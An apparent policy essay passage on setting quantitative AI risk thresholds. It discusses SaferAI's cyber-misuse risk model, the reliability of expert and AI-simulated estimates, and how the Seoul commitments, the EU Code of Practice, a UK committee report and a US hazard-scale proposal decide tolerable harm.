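Researchers have begun to build models that could support this kind of calculation. The most detailed public attempt for cyberattacks comes from a team led by the nonprofit SaferAI: Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine types of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by well-resourced states. For each one, they multiplied four factors:

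yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

They broke the chance of success into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. They estimated every factor for a world with little or no AI, then asked how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks.

Because the four factors are multiplied together, a small increase in each can produce a large increase in expected damage, which a capability threshold can miss. If AI raises each factor by 30%, expected damage almost triples (1.3 to the fourth power is about 2.9). None of the four factors consistently mattered most in the nine models.

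The inputs came mostly from expert judgment. The team approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized company. For each factor and each benchmark task, they gave a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range, which came to about 50 sets of estimates per person. They then discussed their disagreements and estimated everything again. Because this took so long, the team had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, play five imaginary experts for the other eight scenarios.

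On the scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts'. If the human experts are closer to the truth, the results for the other eight scenarios could be much too low.

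The AI models of late 2025 increased the expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios and appeared to reduce it in the other two. The apparent reduction arose partly because the simulated experts believed AI tools would sometimes get in the way of skilled attackers. It was also partly an artefact of the simulated experts' ranges, which were narrower and more symmetrical than those in the baseline. This removed some of the worst outcomes and lowered the average.

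The human experts' ranges widened as the imagined AI became more capable, and the chance of very large losses grew. For this scenario, the average increase in risk was higher than at least three-quarters of the outcomes. A regulator who looked at a typical outcome could therefore approve a model that one who looked at the average would reject. Murray and colleagues suggest that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that losses exceed some amount, which is probably the better measure for catastrophes.

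The nine models assume that attackers can get past an AI company's safeguards, and they don't allow for better defences. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers yet.

### Are the estimates too uncertain to use?

Koessler and colleagues think the main argument against risk thresholds is that risk estimates are unreliable. These estimates are least certain for capabilities that no model has yet, which are the ones a regulator setting thresholds in advance cares most about. Multiplying four estimates that could each be off by a factor of two can give a result that is off by a factor of sixteen.

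A developer that wants to release a model can choose slightly optimistic numbers for every factor and produce a precise-looking risk estimate that is far too low. To make this harder, Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about different stages of an attack. An expert who estimates only how hard it is to obtain a pathogen doesn't know what answer would bring the total below the limit.

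Murray and colleagues reply that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, the simulated experts' estimates imply that AI reduces the risk of espionage, and anyone who doubts this can trace it to particular estimates and correct them. If the simulated experts had written only that AI "does not significantly help" spies, nobody could have found the problem.

A capability threshold depends on the same guesses, even if nobody writes them down. Suppose a company says it will act when its model doubles an attacker's chance of success. With the numbers from the worked example, the company accepts one extra catastrophe per 10,000 years if there is one attempt a year, 10 if there are 10, and 100 if there are 100. If it hasn't estimated the number of attempts, it may not know which of these it has accepted.

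That seems a good answer to people who would use capability thresholds alone, but it doesn't make the risk estimates accurate. A regulator can allow for this with an uncertainty factor, as toxicologists do. If an estimate of added risk might be ten times too low, the regulator can divide the allowance by ten, from 5 catastrophes per 10,000 years to 0.5. With ten attempts a year, the permitted uplift falls from 1.5-fold to 1.05-fold.

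Estimates can also improve when people check them against events. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* gives the example of a model that predicts a tenfold rise in damage. If the damage doesn't rise, analysts know that something in the model is wrong. This works for ransomware, which is common, but hardly at all for engineered pandemics, because decades without one would be consistent with very different levels of risk. Regulators could start with common cybercrimes to learn which experts and methods are reliable, though success there wouldn't guarantee good estimates of rarer attacks.

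For biology, experts can at least estimate the consequences of a trial result before anyone has it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* describes work by Halstead and Righetti, who estimated how much likelier an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would become if AI raised by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering undergraduates who can make a pathogen as complex as influenza. A regulator could ask for such estimates for rises of 5, 10 and 20 points, compare them with the tolerable harm, and set a threshold before the trial begins.

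### What public bodies ask for

At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments said they intended to identify the thresholds at which AI risks would become severe without adequate safeguards. The sixteen companies that made commitments there could define their thresholds by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model. No company had to state a probability or an amount of harm, and each could decide for itself what was intolerable.

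The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for companies to comply with the AI Act, calls for more detail. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, requires a company to write down and justify its criteria for acceptable risk. The criteria include risk tiers, and the company must describe the safeguards it would need at each tier. It must confirm this framework at least two weeks before putting a model on the market. If it then finds the model's risks unacceptable, it must add safeguards and reassess the model.

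According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the tiers must be measurable, based on capabilities and fixed in advance. But each company chooses how much risk it considers acceptable, so two companies could both follow the Code and set very different limits.

The Code also requires a company to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can make this estimate only if its framework includes a tier that none of its models has reached.

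As models improve, this requirement makes the company forecast the next tier, but the tiers don't have to move. The requirement becomes circular only if the company sets each new tier just above its best model. Such a tier would look like a limit on future danger because none of the company's models would have reached it yet. The EU's AI Office therefore has to read the company's justification and check whether it based the tier on an amount of harm or on the previous model's test results. Officials can also use the changelog that the Code requires for every framework update, which must explain what changed and why.

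The experts who led the drafting of this chapter worried that the AI Office wouldn't look far enough ahead itself. They wrote that its staff were constantly working to urgent deadlines, so nobody had the job of following frontier AI and thinking about what it meant for the office. They recommended a separate foresight unit.

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI safety. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements, beginning with "missing definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds". The MPs also found that officials have no legal right to examine models and no power to halt a release. The AI Security Institute, which tested OpenAI's Astra, depends on companies' voluntary cooperation. Defining a tolerable harm would achieve little if the government couldn't find out whether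 a model exceeded it or stop its release.

An American proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, would have federal agencies set hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. The agencies would have six months to publish the scale, which they would model on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories. It would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Government examiners would work inside the leading companies and check that each model's safeguards matched its level.

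A public scale would stop companies from each choosing their own limit. But a hazard scale leaves out how likely the harm is. Two models could have the same hazard level even if anyone could use one and only a few vetted scientists could use the other. The proposal would also have agencies test the levels against real incidents. That is sensible for the lower levels, but capabilities that haven't appeared have caused no incidents. For those, the agencies would need a stated amount of harm and a model of how AI could cause it.

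| Approach | Who decides what is tolerable? | Must anyone state a probability of harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Each company | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Each company, with a written justification | No |
| British committee's report | The government, accountable to Parliament | It calls for risk thresholds |
| American hazard scale | Federal agencies | No |

### Who should decide

A company that releases a dangerous model gets most of the profit, while people who never used it bear much of the risk. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators therefore have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies to set the limit. The British committee goes further and says the government, "accountable to Parliament", must decide which risks society should accept. The committee's position is stronger, because a regulator can't use its expertise to decide how many deaths a cure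 for cancer is worth.

Governments can't avoid this kind of judgment by choosing a technical method. Some regulators have looked at the risks people already accept, such as those of driving. But drivers choose to drive and benefit from it, while nobody chooses to be exposed to an engineered virus. Maritime regulators compared risks with benefits using a ratio from aviation, and measured the benefits by companies' revenue. AI companies' revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery that everyone can use. Regulators also couldn't tell from revenue who would gain and who might die.

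Elected politicians may be reluctant to announce that they will tolerate 5 extra catastrophes per 10,000 years, because critics would ask why the number isn't zero. But a government that allows the release of capable models has already accepted some risk, and without a number voters can't object that the risk is too high. Officials could make the decision easier to discuss by publishing several options, each with the expected deaths, the AI capabilities it would allow and the medical or economic benefits people might lose. American nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals.

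Politicians can leave the rest of the calculation to others. Intelligence agencies can estimate how many people are trying to cause a catastrophe, and independent evaluators can measure how much a model would help them. The regulator can then set the capability threshold and divide the allowance among developers. If there turn out to be more attackers than expected, the regulator should tighten the threshold without asking Parliament to reconsider the tolerable harm. But officials who want to raise the allowance because today's models exceed it should have to ask Parliament.

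One parliament can't set the limit for every country, however. The British committee notes that most leading models come from companies in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law. An attack could also kill people in countries that had no vote on the limit. National allowances also add up. If twenty governments each tolerated 5 extra catastrophes per 10,000 years from their own developers, the world would be tolerating an extra catastrophe every century.
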